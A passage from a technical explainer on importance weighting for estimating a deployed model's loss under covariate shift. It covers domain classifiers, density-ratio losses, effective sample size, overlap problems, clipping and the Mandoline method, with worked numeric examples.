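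Random forests fall in between. Each tree trains on a resample that contains any given input with probability about 0.63. Suppose the inputs in the running example also have irrelevant features that make each one unique. For a source input, the fully grown trees that trained on it output 0, and the others output 0.2 on average in A and 0.6 in B. The forest's outputs are then about 0.07 and 0.22, and the weights are 0.16 and 0.57. The estimated R_q is 0.144, which misses a third of the rise.

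Cross-fitting prevents this. The evaluator splits both samples into, say, five folds, trains the classifier on four folds of each, and uses it to compute π only for the source inputs in the fifth. After five rounds, every source example has a weight from a classifier that never trained on it. Shi and colleagues do the same for each of their two labelled sources. Tuning and calibration should use only the training folds, since otherwise the left-out inputs influence their own weights. Related records, such as several visits by one patient, should go into the same fold, because a classifier that has memorised a patient will recognise the next visit.

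Particle physicists take this precaution on a much larger scale. *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (2024) uses classifiers to estimate density ratios between simulated collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The physicists split the data ten ways and averaged ensembles of 500 networks, which took about 4,000 hours of GPU time to train.

A cross-fitted classifier can still be overconfident, so it needs regularisation, calibration or both. A single fully grown tree, for example, outputs 0 or 1 even for inputs it was not trained on, so some left-out source examples would get infinite weights.

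### Estimating the ratio directly

Some methods skip the classifier and fit the weights themselves.

Kernel mean matching chooses weights that make the source averages of a very large family of functions equal to the target averages. With a kernel K that measures how similar two inputs are, it minimises

‖(1/n_p) Σ w_i K(x_i, ·) − (1/n_q) Σ K(x′_j, ·)‖²,

where x_i are source inputs and x′_j are target inputs. The large family matters because, as Kimura and Hino point out, matching a finite number of moments need not give the true ratio even with unlimited data. The method produces weights only for the source examples it was given. Hines and Miles (2026), in *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression*, object that methods of this type cannot be cross-validated, since they give no weight for a new input.

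The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) fits a function ŵ(x) so that ŵ(x)p(x) is as close as possible to q(x) in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It does this by maximising the average of log ŵ over the target inputs while holding the average of ŵ over the source inputs at 1.

Least-squares importance fitting minimises E_p[(ŵ − w)²]. The true w is unknown, but E_p[ŵw] equals E_q[ŵ], so the objective is E_p[ŵ²] − 2E_q[ŵ] plus a constant. The evaluator can estimate both terms by averaging over inputs they already have.

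These objectives can fail badly with neural networks through what Kato and Teshima (2020) call train-loss hacking in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*. A flexible network can raise ŵ at the target training inputs while keeping it low at the source inputs, as if the two distributions did not overlap. The term −2E_q[ŵ] then falls without limit. *Alpha-divergence loss function for neural density ratio estimation* (2024) describes the same weakness in the Kullback–Leibler objective.

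Capping the network's output doesn't solve the problem, because the output settles at the cap. Kato and Teshima instead assume an upper limit on the true ratio. One part of the objective then cannot be negative in the population, so they set it to zero whenever its sample estimate is negative. In their experiments, a loose guess at the limit was good enough.

### One family of losses

Classifiers and direct methods turn out to be closely related. Take a convex function F, and at each input measure the gap, at the true weight w, between F and the straight line that touches F at ŵ. The average gap is a Bregman divergence:

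D_F = E_p[F(w) − F(ŵ) − F′(ŵ)(w − ŵ)].

It is zero only if the weights are right. Dropping the part that doesn't depend on ŵ leaves E_p[F′(ŵ)ŵ − F(ŵ)] − E_q[F′(ŵ)], which unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate. Different choices of F give the different methods, and the second derivative F″ determines which weights it is most important to get right:

| Method | F(t) | F″(t) | Penalty for a small error at weight 0.5, relative to weight 3 |
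|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares fitting, kernel mean matching | t²/2 | 1 | 1 |
| KLIEP | t log t − t | 1/t | 6 |
| Classifier with cross-entropy | t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t) | 1/[t(1 + t)] | 16 |
| Itakura–Saito | −log t − 1 | 1/t² | 36 |

The cross-entropy row applies when the two samples count equally in training. The Itakura–Saito divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with source and target swapped. Hines and Miles prove that every such loss for the ratio corresponds to a proper loss for a classifier, and vice versa. Choosing between a classifier and a direct method therefore largely means choosing F and the kind of model to fit.

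There is some disagreement about which F is best. Zellinger (2024), in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, objects that the usual losses favour accuracy on small ratios, although large ones matter more in many applications. He derives the exact form a classification loss must have to minimise a given Bregman divergence, and uses it to build a loss with F″(t) = e^(2t), which favours large ratios. In one illustration, he fitted a ratio model too simple to match the true ratio. Different losses then gave different answers even with unlimited data, and his was more accurate where the ratio was large.

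He then used the weights on 484 real tasks that involved choosing or combining models for a new domain. For choosing a model, his loss and the logistic loss gave average accuracies within about 0.3 percentage points of each other on all three data collections. For combining models, his loss gave average accuracies 0.1 to 1.5 points higher.

Hines and Miles recommend nearly the opposite. They simulated data with 20 features, trained on 2,000 observations, and used the estimated ratios to compute a weighted average outcome whose true value was 1. With boosted trees, the median error relative to using the true ratios was 0.244 for least squares, 0.188 for Kullback–Leibler, 0.121 for cross-entropy and 0.076 for Itakura–Saito. Neural networks had much smaller errors, but the loss functions ranked in the same order. When the true ratios were all close to 1, the choice of loss function had no clear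 effect. They think least squares probably overfits the large ratios, and they recommend cross-entropy or Itakura–Saito where that is a concern.

The two results are probably compatible. Zellinger's illustration has a rigid model and unlimited data, so the classifier's training loss determines where the unavoidable error falls. Hines and Miles had flexible models and limited data, and noise in the largest ratios caused the problem. Most evaluators' situations are closer to the second, so cross-entropy is a sensible default.

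Much of the theory behind these methods assumes that the ratio w stays below some fixed number. This assumption fails even for two normal distributions with the same variance but different means. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, address the problem by first comparing the target with a mixture of source and target. If α is the target's share of the mixture, this relative ratio is w/(αw + 1 − α), which never exceeds 1/α. They estimate the relative ratio with a kernel method, cut off the highest values, and convert the result back into an ordinary ratio.

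The error in estimating the relative ratio provably shrinks at the best possible rate for that ratio's smoothness. The ordinary ratio converges more slowly, but comes close to the same rate if all its moments are finite. These rates are slow. At one moderate level of smoothness, the error is inversely proportional to the cube root of the sample size, so reducing it to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many inputs.

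A domain classifier's output π is already the relative ratio multiplied by the target's share of the pool. But as Liu and colleagues note, the theory for classifiers usually assumes that the true ratio has a particular parametric form, so their guarantees do not carry over automatically.

### Checks that need no labels

True weights average 1 over the source, and for any function g of the inputs, the weighted source average of g equals its plain average over the target. An evaluator can check both properties with inputs alone. The table applies them to the faulty classifiers from this section, where the weighted share of B should be 0.6:

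| Classifier | Weights on A and B | Mean weight | Weighted share of B | Estimated R_q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 and 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.170 |
| Overconfident | 0.11 and 18 | 3.68 | 0.98 | 0.245 |
| Outputs of 0.3 and 0.51 | 0.86 and 2.08 | 1.10 | 0.38 | 0.126 |
| Forest without cross-fitting | 0.16 and 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.144 |
| Constant output | 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.090 |

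With correct weights and 1,000 source examples, the mean weight would be within about 0.06 of 1 in 95% of samples. Checking the mean is a good way to detect overfitting. In *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), the average ratio from a network trained with a least-squares loss kept falling during training, when it should have stayed at its true value. But a constant classifier passes this check perfectly while missing the whole rise in loss. Any set of weights whose errors cancel in the mean also passes. KLIEP forces the mean weight to be 1 on its own training inputs, so passing the check there is not evidence that its weights are correct.

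Comparing feature means catches the constant classifier, because the weighted share of B is 0.2 instead of 0.6, but it misses differences that don't affect the means. In the example with variances of 1 and 1.5, the mean is 0 in both distributions, and the error shows up only in the average of x². The best function to compare would be the conditional loss μ, since its target average is R_q, but the evaluator doesn't know μ. The evaluator can instead compare the deployed model's predictions, or its confidence in them, which are available for both samples and are often somewhat related to the loss. Enabe and Provasi force their weights to match chosen averages during training, so only functions left out of the training can properly test those weights.

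*An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* compares histograms instead of means, including one of a physical quantity that the networks did not receive as an input. The physicists also check the mean weight, which can reveal numerical problems when the networks' outputs are very close to 0 or 1. Histograms become hard to read beyond two dimensions, so they suggest training a second classifier to distinguish the reweighted source from the target. If the weights are exact, the second classifier will do no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5 on held-out inputs.

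An AUROC of 0.5 shows only that the second classifier found no difference, although *Likelihood-free MCMC with Amortized Approximate Ratio Estimators* (2019) takes it as a sign that the ratio is right. A second logistic regression on x alone would fail just as the first one did in the variance example. The ATLAS physicists note that the second network can be larger than the first, which helps. But an AUROC averages over all inputs, so it can easily miss a bad error in a small region, such as a handful of source examples with enormous weights.

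Passing the test doesn't bound the error in R_q, because any classifier's accuracy gives only a lower bound on total variation. Failing it isn't conclusive either, because the remaining difference may be as harmless as the change of machines.

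## What happens when the two distributions barely overlap?

If some target inputs never occur in the source, even exact weights cannot account for them. If they occur there but are rare, the estimate depends on a few examples with very large weights.

### Target inputs that never occur in the source

Suppose the target in the running example also contains a third group, C, that never occurs in the source. The target is now 30% A, 50% B and 20% C, while the source is still 80% A and 20% B. The weights are 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 on A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 on B, and the plain estimate of R_q is

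0.8 × 0.375 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.25 = 0.14.

The weights average only 0.8, so the self-normalised estimate is 0.14/0.8 = 0.175.

The true risk is 0.14 + 0.2 × μ(C), and the evaluator has no data on μ(C). If losses lie between 0 and 1, the true risk can be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.34. The plain estimate is right only if the model never errs on C, and the self-normalised estimate is right only if the model's error rate on C equals its average over the rest of the target.

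The width of this range, 0.2, is the share of the target that the source does not cover. The same holds for any pair of distributions, because the target risk splits into two parts:

R_q = E_p[wℓ] + ∫ μ(x) q(x) dx, with the integral taken over inputs where p(x) = 0.

Weighting estimates the part of the target loss that comes from inputs the source data covers. If losses are between 0 and 1, the part from the uncovered region C is between 0 and C's share of the target data. More source data makes the estimate of the first part more precise but doesn't narrow this range, and if the loss has no maximum, as with squared error, the range has no upper limit. The range can still be informative. Here the source risk is 0.09 and the target risk is at least 0.14, so the loss has risen by at least 0.05 however the model performs on C.

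None of the source weights is extreme, so they give little warning of the problem. The evaluator should therefore also look at π on the target inputs, where a flexible classifier would output nearly 1 for about 100 inputs out of 500. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends a similar check, plotting the estimated log ratios for both samples and looking for extreme values. The average source weight can also reveal the problem. If the weights are exact, it estimates the share of the target distribution that the source covers, and with 1,000 source examples it would usually be within about 0.05 of 0.8. Self-normalising hides this shortfall, as does any method that forces the weights to average 1.

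No sample can show that a group is absent from the source. If C made up 0.3% of the source, a sample of 1,000 source examples would still contain none of it about one time in 20.

### Effective sample size

The usual measure of thin overlap is the effective sample size, (Σ w_i)²/Σ w_i². In the original two-group example, the weights of the 1,000 source examples sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9 = 2,000. The effective sample size is 1,000²/2,000 = 500, so the weighted sample estimates the target loss roughly as precisely as 500 labelled target examples would.

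In large samples, the effective share (the effective sample size divided by the number of examples) approaches 1/E_p[w²]. *Risk-Calibrated Balancing for High-Dimensional Causal Extrapolation* (2026) notes that E_p[w²] equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far the target is from the source. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that a weighted average of any bounded quantity is accurate once the number of examples is much larger than E_p[w²].

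The formula for effective sample size uses only the weights, not the losses. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) warns that this can cause a substantial error. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) argues that the formula's derivation involves so many approximations that the result is hard to defend even as a rough value.

In the running example, the error is moderate. The self-normalised estimate has a standard error of about 0.019, which is what 390 labelled target examples would give, not 500, because the model errs most on B, where the weights are large. For the harmless change of machines, the weights are the same but unrelated to the loss, so 500 is correct.

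### How quickly the effective share falls

Suppose the input is a single number, normally distributed with variance 1 in both places, with mean 0 in the source and mean m in the target. The weight is then w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2), and

E_p[w²] = exp(−m²) × E_p[exp(2mX)] = exp(−m²) × exp(2m²) = exp(m²).

This also follows from a general formula for normal distributions in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018). The effective share is therefore exp(−m²), which falls very quickly:

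| Difference in means, m | Best possible balanced accuracy | Effective share | Source examples needed for an effective 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 78% | 128 |
| 1 | 69% | 37% | 272 |
| 2 | 84% | 1.8% | 5,460 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.01% | 810,000 |

With several independent features, the squared differences add up. If each of 20 features shifts by 0.5, the total is 20 × 0.25 = 5 and the effective share is exp(−5), or 0.7%, so 1,000 source examples would have an effective sample size of about seven. Any one of these shifts alone would leave 78%. The best possible domain classifier would have a balanced accuracy of only 87%, which an evaluator might well take as a sign of decent overlap.

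A difference in spread can harm the estimate more than a difference in means. Suppose both distributions have mean 0, with variance 1 in the source and s in the target. For s below 2, the effective share is √(s(2 − s)), which is 87% at s = 1.5 and 44% at s = 1.9. When s is 2 or more, E_p[w²] is infinite because the squared weight grows at least as fast in the tails as the source density shrinks. The weighted average still converges for a bounded loss, but the usual standard errors are no longer reliable.

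Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, state the same condition as a requirement that the source's standard deviation be more than 0.707 times the target's. They also trained classifiers with exact weights on simulated data. The classifiers learned fairly quickly when the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, but when it was 0.3 times the target's, their error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training examples.

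More data doesn't necessarily fix this. When the target has ten times the source's standard deviation, Cortes and colleagues find that the largest weight in a sample of n examples is of order n^0.99. This is nearly proportional to n, so a few extreme points still dominate the average as the sample grows.

A target narrower than the source does not cause this problem. With a target variance of 0.5, no weight exceeds 1.41. An evaluator who can choose the test data should therefore prefer data more varied than the data expected in deployment.

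Unbounded weights are not always a problem either. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the source is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target has density −log x. The weight goes to infinity near 0, but the mean squared weight is 2, so the effective share is 50%, the same as in the running example.

### Why many features make overlap unlikely

Strict overlap means that π stays between some η and 1 − η for every input. Estimating R_q requires only the upper limit, which is equivalent to a limit on the weights. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) argue in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that, with many features, strict overlap is a much stronger assumption than it looks.

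Analysts comparing treated and untreated patients include many features to avoid leaving out anything that matters, but each added feature also makes the two groups easier to tell apart. A model evaluator has the same dilemma, because the covariate shift assumption is more plausible when the inputs record more of what determines the label, but the added inputs also make the training and deployment data easier to tell apart.

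Under strict overlap with η = 0.05, no domain classifier can be right more than 95% of the time, so a held-out accuracy reliably above that would show that strict overlap fails. D'Amour and colleagues also prove that strict overlap puts a fixed limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two groups. Each feature that differs between the groups in a way the other features don't already capture adds to the divergence, so the average addition must shrink toward zero as the number of features grows.

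Small differences across many features can leave two distributions with little overlap. Suppose each of k yes-or-no features is "yes" for 50% of source inputs and 60% of target inputs, independently of the others. An input with "yes" on all k features has weight 1.2^k. With samples of equal size, η = 0.05 allows weights up to 19, which 1.2^k exceeds once k reaches 17. The effective share is still 51% with 17 features, because inputs with such large weights are rare, but it falls to 2% with 100. Many patient charts have more than 100 entries.

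Real features are seldom independent, and D'Amour and colleagues show that the limit is less severe when features are highly correlated. If a few features account for the whole difference between the two groups, overlap in those features is enough. This is one reason to choose the classifier's features carefully.

### The density chasm

The calculations so far used exact weights. When the two samples are nearly separable, the weights are also hard to estimate, because very different weights give the classifier almost the same training loss. Suppose the samples are equal in size and the correct output for some target input is 0.999999. An output of 0.999 raises the cross-entropy on that input by only about 0.001 but gives a weight of 999 instead of 999,999.

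Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. In their experiments, it appeared once the Kullback–Leibler divergence exceeded about 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms). They demonstrated it on two normal distributions, one very narrow and one broad, using a classifier of the correct form with a single parameter to fit. With 10,000 samples, the fitted parameter was still far from its correct value, and the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

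One remedy is to build a chain of intermediate data sets between the two samples, estimate the density ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiply the results. Neighbouring sets are harder to tell apart than the original two samples, so the classifier has to learn real probabilities. This method worked almost perfectly in a test on two normal distributions.

In *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023) applied a chain of classifiers to two narrow, well-separated normal distributions. Each classifier was accurate on the data it had trained on, but multiplying their estimated ratios requires every classifier to score inputs from both ends of the chain, and their scores for those inputs were wrong. Srivastava and colleagues instead train one classifier to distinguish among the two samples and some auxiliary samples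 that overlap with both.

Other methods replace the chain with a continuous path. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) says that this eases the problem but usually requires computationally intensive numerical integration, which the paper tries to avoid by approximating the whole path in one step. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) repeats the objection that the inputs of interest may be far from some or all of the intermediate distributions.

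A more accurate density ratio would not fix the loss estimate when the distributions are this far apart. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that, in fairly general conditions, importance sampling requires about exp(D) examples even with exact weights, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the source. At 20 nats, that is about 485 million labelled source examples. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives the exact statement. In practice, the effective sample size would become too small long before the divergence reached 20 nats. In the example with 20 shifted features, the divergence is only 2.5 nats, and the effective sample size is already down to 0.7% of the actual sample size.

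### When the effective sample size looks healthy

An effective sample size computed from a sample reflects only the inputs in that sample. Suppose group C does occur in the source after all, but makes up just 0.1% of it, with B reduced to 19.9%. The weight on C is 0.2/0.001 = 200, and the true effective share is 2.4%. About 37% of samples of 1,000 contain no C at all. Those samples give an effective sample size near 470, with no sign of a problem. A sample with a single C gives about 24, so it looks much worse even though it is more informative.

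The plain estimates are lopsided for the same reason. Suppose the model is wrong on half of C, so the true risk is 0.24. About 61% of samples contain no C example that the model gets wrong, and their estimates centre on 0.14. Another 30% contain exactly one, which adds 200/1,000 = 0.2 and moves the centre to 0.34. The remaining 9% contain two or more, and their estimates centre on 0.54 or higher.

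The skewed estimates that Kouw and Loog found in small samples came from a much milder shift, with a standard deviation of 0.75 in the source and 1 in the target, which gives an effective share of 63%. When they used the estimates to choose how strongly to regularise a model, data sets that gave low estimates of the risk led to too much regularisation, and those that gave high estimates led to too little. With 32 examples, this difference had nearly disappeared. They expect problems with more features to require more data, and they say the skew reverses when the source is wider than the target.

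A common check is to estimate the variance of the weighted average from the same sample and stop sampling when the estimate is small enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, for any chosen tolerance, a sample size that depends only on the tolerance will very probably pass this check, however far apart the two distributions are. The effective sample size can also be misleading, because its formula never gives less than 1. For normal distributions with means 3 apart, 1,000 source examples have a true effective sample size of about 0.12.

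Wrong weights can also look healthier than right ones. The classifier with a constant output, for example, has a perfect effective sample size.

*Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (Burman, Gamalo and colleagues, 2026) reports a less extreme version in simulations that weighted trial patients to resemble patients in ordinary care. As the two populations moved apart, the effective sample size fell only from 899 to 644 for weights from a misspecified logistic regression, but from 828 to 134 for weights from the paper's own method, which forces chosen averages to match. Yet at the largest shift, estimates using the logistic weights had nearly seven times as much bias as those using the paper's method, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 58% of the time. Effective sample size is therefore good evidence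 of trouble when it is low, but a high value is little reassurance unless the weighted source also matches the target.

### Clipping, trimming and relative weights

Clipping replaces every weight above some cap c with c. In the two-group example, a cap of 2 raises the effective sample size from 500 to 640, but it lowers the plain estimate from 0.17 to 0.12 and the self-normalised one to 0.15. When losses cannot be negative, clipping biases the plain estimate downward by E_p[(w − c)ℓ] over the inputs with weights above c.

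If the loss is between 0 and 1, the evaluator can bound this bias. When the weights are exact apart from the clipping, the true risk is at least the plain estimate computed with clipped weights, and exceeds it by at most 1 minus the average clipped weight. Here the estimate is 0.12 and the clipped weights average 0.8, so the true risk is between 0.12 and 0.32. The bound also covers target inputs that the source lacks, since they lower the average weight too.

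Whether clipping is worthwhile depends on the sample size. With 100 source examples, the typical error (root mean square) of the self-normalised estimate is about 0.060 without clipping and 0.055 with it. With 1,000 examples, it is about 0.019 without clipping and 0.026 with it. The bias from a fixed cap stays the same as the sample grows, so clipping eventually increases the error.

Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov (2026), in *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling*, tested this trade-off on Californian housing data with a simulated outcome, drawing 256 source examples at a time. They compared exact weights with kernel mean matching, capped at 10, and measured the average error in the target mean:

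| Shift | No weights | Exact weights | Capped matching | Effective sample size, exact | Effective sample size, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 256 | 218 |
| Moderate | 0.079 | 0.037 | 0.035 | 87 | 72 |
| Strong | 0.163 | 0.065 | 0.046 | 22 | 27 |
| Very strong | 0.240 | 0.101 | 0.126 | 10 | 26 |

The capped weights did better under the strong shift and worse under the very strong one, although their effective sample size was higher in both cases. Under the very strong shift the true ratio reached about 4,740, so a cap of 10 removed too much of the correction. When Cortes and colleagues capped weights to train classifiers, the cap made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. They expect capping to be more useful when the large weights come from estimation error than when they reflect the true ratio.

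Trimming drops the inputs for which π is too extreme and estimates the risk on the rest of the target. This avoids guessing about regions with little data, but the estimate no longer covers the whole target. In the three-group example, trimming C leaves a target that is 37.5% A and 62.5% B, with a risk of 0.175. This equals the earlier self-normalised estimate, so an evaluator who self-normalises has in effect trimmed C, perhaps without noticing. The dropped share of the target, here 20%, belongs next to the estimate, particularly because models often fail on unfamiliar inputs.

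Trimming can also leave very few inputs. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of pooled inputs with π between η and 1 − η is at most the best classifier's error rate divided by η. If the best classifier is right 99% of the time, at most a tenth of the pooled inputs have π between 0.1 and 0.9.

The bounded relative weight, w/(αw + 1 − α), would give the right answer for labelled examples drawn from the mixture of source and target, but the evaluator has labels only from the source. Applied to source examples and self-normalised, it gives the risk on a population somewhere between the source and the target. Raising the weights to a power below 1 has a similar effect, and *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the same trade-off between correcting the shift and inflating the variance. The self-normalised estimates for the two-group example show how much of the correction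 each method gives up:

| Weights | On A and B | Weighted share of B | Estimated R_q | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.5 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.170 | 500 |
| Relative, α = 0.1 | 0.53 and 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.159 | 576 |
| Clipped at 2 | 0.5 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 640 |
| Square root | 0.71 and 1.73 | 0.38 | 0.126 | 832 |
| Relative, α = 0.5 | 0.67 and 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.122 | 862 |
| None | 1 and 1 | 0.20 | 0.090 | 1,000 |

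With the relative ratio, every gain in effective sample size moves the estimate toward the source risk, and so toward the conclusion that the loss has not changed. Liu and colleagues convert the relative ratio back to the ordinary one, which avoids most of this bias but brings back the large weights, up to a limit they set.

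## Which features should the domain classifier see?

Adding features makes covariate shift more plausible but tends to reduce overlap, so the evaluator has to choose which ones the domain classifier uses. It can use fewer features than the deployed model or, as Morrison and colleagues allow, features that the model doesn't use, such as a person's education when the model predicts employment from other census entries.

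### What the features have to preserve

Let V be the features that the classifier sees. Weighting on V gives the right target risk if V has overlap and the expected loss given V is the same in both distributions:

E_q[ℓ | V] = E_p[ℓ | V].

The target risk is then

R_q = E_q[E_q[ℓ | V]] = E_q[E_p[ℓ | V]] = E_p[w(V) ℓ], with w(V) = q(V)/p(V),

and a classifier trained on V alone estimates exactly this ratio.

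The condition can hold even when the covariate shift assumption fails. If a model errs on 10% of patients with flu and 10% of patients without it, its expected loss stays at 0.1 no matter how common flu becomes.

However, the model's squared error can differ between the two populations even when the average label given the features is the same in both, as Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021) point out in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*. The expected squared error at an input is the squared gap between the prediction and the average label, plus the variance of the label at that input. If house prices become more scattered around the same averages, the squared error rises.

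### Features that shift and affect the loss

Suppose that in the running example the change from A to B and the harmless change of machines happen together, independently of each other. The classifier could see the group, the machine, both or neither. With exact weights and 1,000 source examples, the results are:

| Features | Largest weight | Effective sample size | Estimated R_q |
|---|---|---|---|
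| Group and machine | 9 | 250 | 0.17 |
| Group | 3 | 500 | 0.17 |
| Machine | 3 | 500 | 0.09 |
| Neither | 1 | 1,000 | 0.09 |

The true risk is 0.17. Dropping the machine feature has no downside and reduces the standard error from about 0.027 to 0.019. Dropping the group feature instead gives the same effective sample size but misses the whole rise in loss.

Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap*, prove general versions of both effects. They study treatment effects, with untreated patients in the role of the source and treated patients in the role of the target, but note that their results extend to covariate shift. If covariate shift holds for the full input X, then

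R_q − E_p[w(V) ℓ] = E_p[Cov_p(μ(X), w(X) | V)]

E_p[w(X)²] − E_p[w(V)²] = E_p[Var_p(w(X) | V)].

The first line gives the bias from using V instead of X. This bias is zero if, among inputs with the same V, the true weight is unrelated to the loss. The second line is never negative, so dropping features can't reduce the effective share when the weights are exact. In the example, dropping either feature lowers E_p[w²] from 4 to 2, but the bias is 0 if the evaluator drops the machine and 0.08 if the evaluator drops the group.

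Steingrimsson and colleagues introduced the term "prediction error modifier" for a feature that the expected loss varies with. Whether a feature is a modifier depends on the model and the loss function. A strong predictor of the label may not be a modifier, because the model may predict equally well at all of its values. A feature can also be a modifier even when the model is correctly specified. In their simulated data, the label becomes noisier as the input increases, so such a model still has larger squared errors at high inputs.

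The evaluator can look for modifiers in the labelled source data by predicting the loss from the candidate features. Testing the features one at a time is risky. Suppose the model's error rate is 4% on A and 29% on B with the old machine, and 9% on both groups with the new one. The source average is then 9% on either machine, so the machine looks irrelevant. But weighting on the group alone gives an estimated target risk of 0.17, when the true value is 0.13. The evaluator should therefore check whether a feature helps predict the loss once the others are included, preferably on examples that are not also used in the loss estimate. A small source sample may not reveal a modifier, so a feature that could plausibly affect the loss is probably worth keeping unless it seriously reduces overlap.

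The domain classifier's accuracy is a bad criterion for choosing features because it favours those that best separate the samples. In the example, the machine separates them exactly as well as the group does. For transporting treatment effects, *Variable selection for transportability* (Mehrotra, 2019) similarly recommends prioritising all causes of the outcome over variables that may differ between the populations.

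The choice of features can matter more than the accuracy of the weights. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) reports experiments that used weighted data to train models. Selecting features before weighting raised the effective sample size and improved the models. Weighting on all features could fail even with the true weights, so the paper attributes the failures mainly to small effective sample sizes rather than to errors in estimating the weights.

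### Mandoline

*MANDOLINE* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022) introduced the approach of weighting test data on a few properties chosen by people. Earlier methods for reducing the number of dimensions generally looked for a linear combination of features. With Mandoline, users instead write slicing functions, each of which answers a yes-or-no question about an input or abstains. For a model that classifies the sentiment of reviews, a slicing function might check for the word "not". Slicing functions can also use recorded metadata, such as whether someone has labelled a photograph as blurry.

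Chen and colleagues divide the properties of an input into four kinds:

| Properties | Distribution shifts? | Relevant to the task? | Known to the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, g | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden, h | Yes | Yes | No |
| Irrelevant, a | Yes | No | Either |
| Stable, b | No | Either | Either |

Weighting on g and h together provably gives the correct target risk. The slicing functions are meant to capture g, and the method works best when little is left in h.

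An example with two features shows why leaving one out can be essential. The feature x₁ is normally distributed in both the source and the target, but with a different mean and variance in each. The feature x₂ is between 0 and 1 in the source and between −1 and 0 in the target, and it does not affect the loss. If the classifier sees both features, no source input can occur in the target, so every weight is zero and the plain estimate of R_q is zero, however badly the model does. Weighting on x₁ alone gives the right answer.

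The example depends on knowing that x₂ is irrelevant. The source has no negative values of x₂, so its losses can't show how the model performs on them. Likewise, if the source hospital treats only adults, dropping age from the classifier's features would produce reasonable-looking weights even though the source data contain no evidence about children.

Stable properties can also make the estimate less accurate, because the classifier has to learn to ignore them. Chen and colleagues simulated 1,000 source and 10,000 target examples and added pure noise features. The error of the classifier-weighted estimate rose rapidly once there were about as many noise features as source examples, and eventually the estimate was no better than the unadjusted source average.

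Mandoline computes its weights with a version of KLIEP, using the slices and selected pairs of slices as features. It also corrects for errors in the slicing functions. For each function, the user supplies the probability that the property is really present given the function's output, separately for the source and the target. Mandoline estimates weights for the real property and then averages them over its possible values for each example.

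In the running example, suppose a keyword search flags 80% of B and 10% of A. Weighting on the flag gives an estimated R_q of 0.124, which captures less than half the true rise because flagged and unflagged inputs are both mixtures of A and B. If the search flags only 50% of B in the target, the estimate falls to 0.102. An exact correction for this change in the search's reliability brings the estimate back to 0.124 but not to 0.17, because the evaluator still can't tell which source examples belong to B.

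The paper's error bound has three terms. With probability at least 1 − ε,

|R_q − estimate| ≤ ∫ |q(h|g) − p(h|g)| q(g) dx + rM × (correction errors) + M̂(c + 1)√(log(4/ε)/n_p).

The integral measures how much the hidden properties shift among inputs that look the same to the user. More data doesn't reduce it. It can also be much larger than the actual bias. If the user models only the machine in the example above, the integral is 0.8, while the actual bias is 0.08.

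The middle term covers mistakes in the probabilities that the user supplies for the noise correction. M is the largest true weight on g, and the factor r grows with the mistakes, so the same mistake can do more harm when the shift is large.

The last term, sampling error, is proportional to M̂, the largest estimated weight, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of source examples. The value of c depends on how the losses are distributed. Adding a slice can therefore reduce the integral but increase the other two terms.

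The bound doesn't seem to account for the information lost through an unreliable slicing function. With the keyword search and an exact correction, the first two terms are zero, yet the estimate stays at 0.124 even with unlimited data. A simulation by Chen and colleagues shows an extreme case of the same problem, in which the slicing functions carried no information about the real properties and the shift stayed entirely uncorrected even with exact correction probabilities.

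### Mandoline on real data

In most of their tests, Chen and colleagues compared Mandoline with weights from a logistic regression on a neural network's features. These are the average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points:

| Test | Unadjusted | Classifier weights | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| CivilComments | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| SNLI to MNLI, eight models | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

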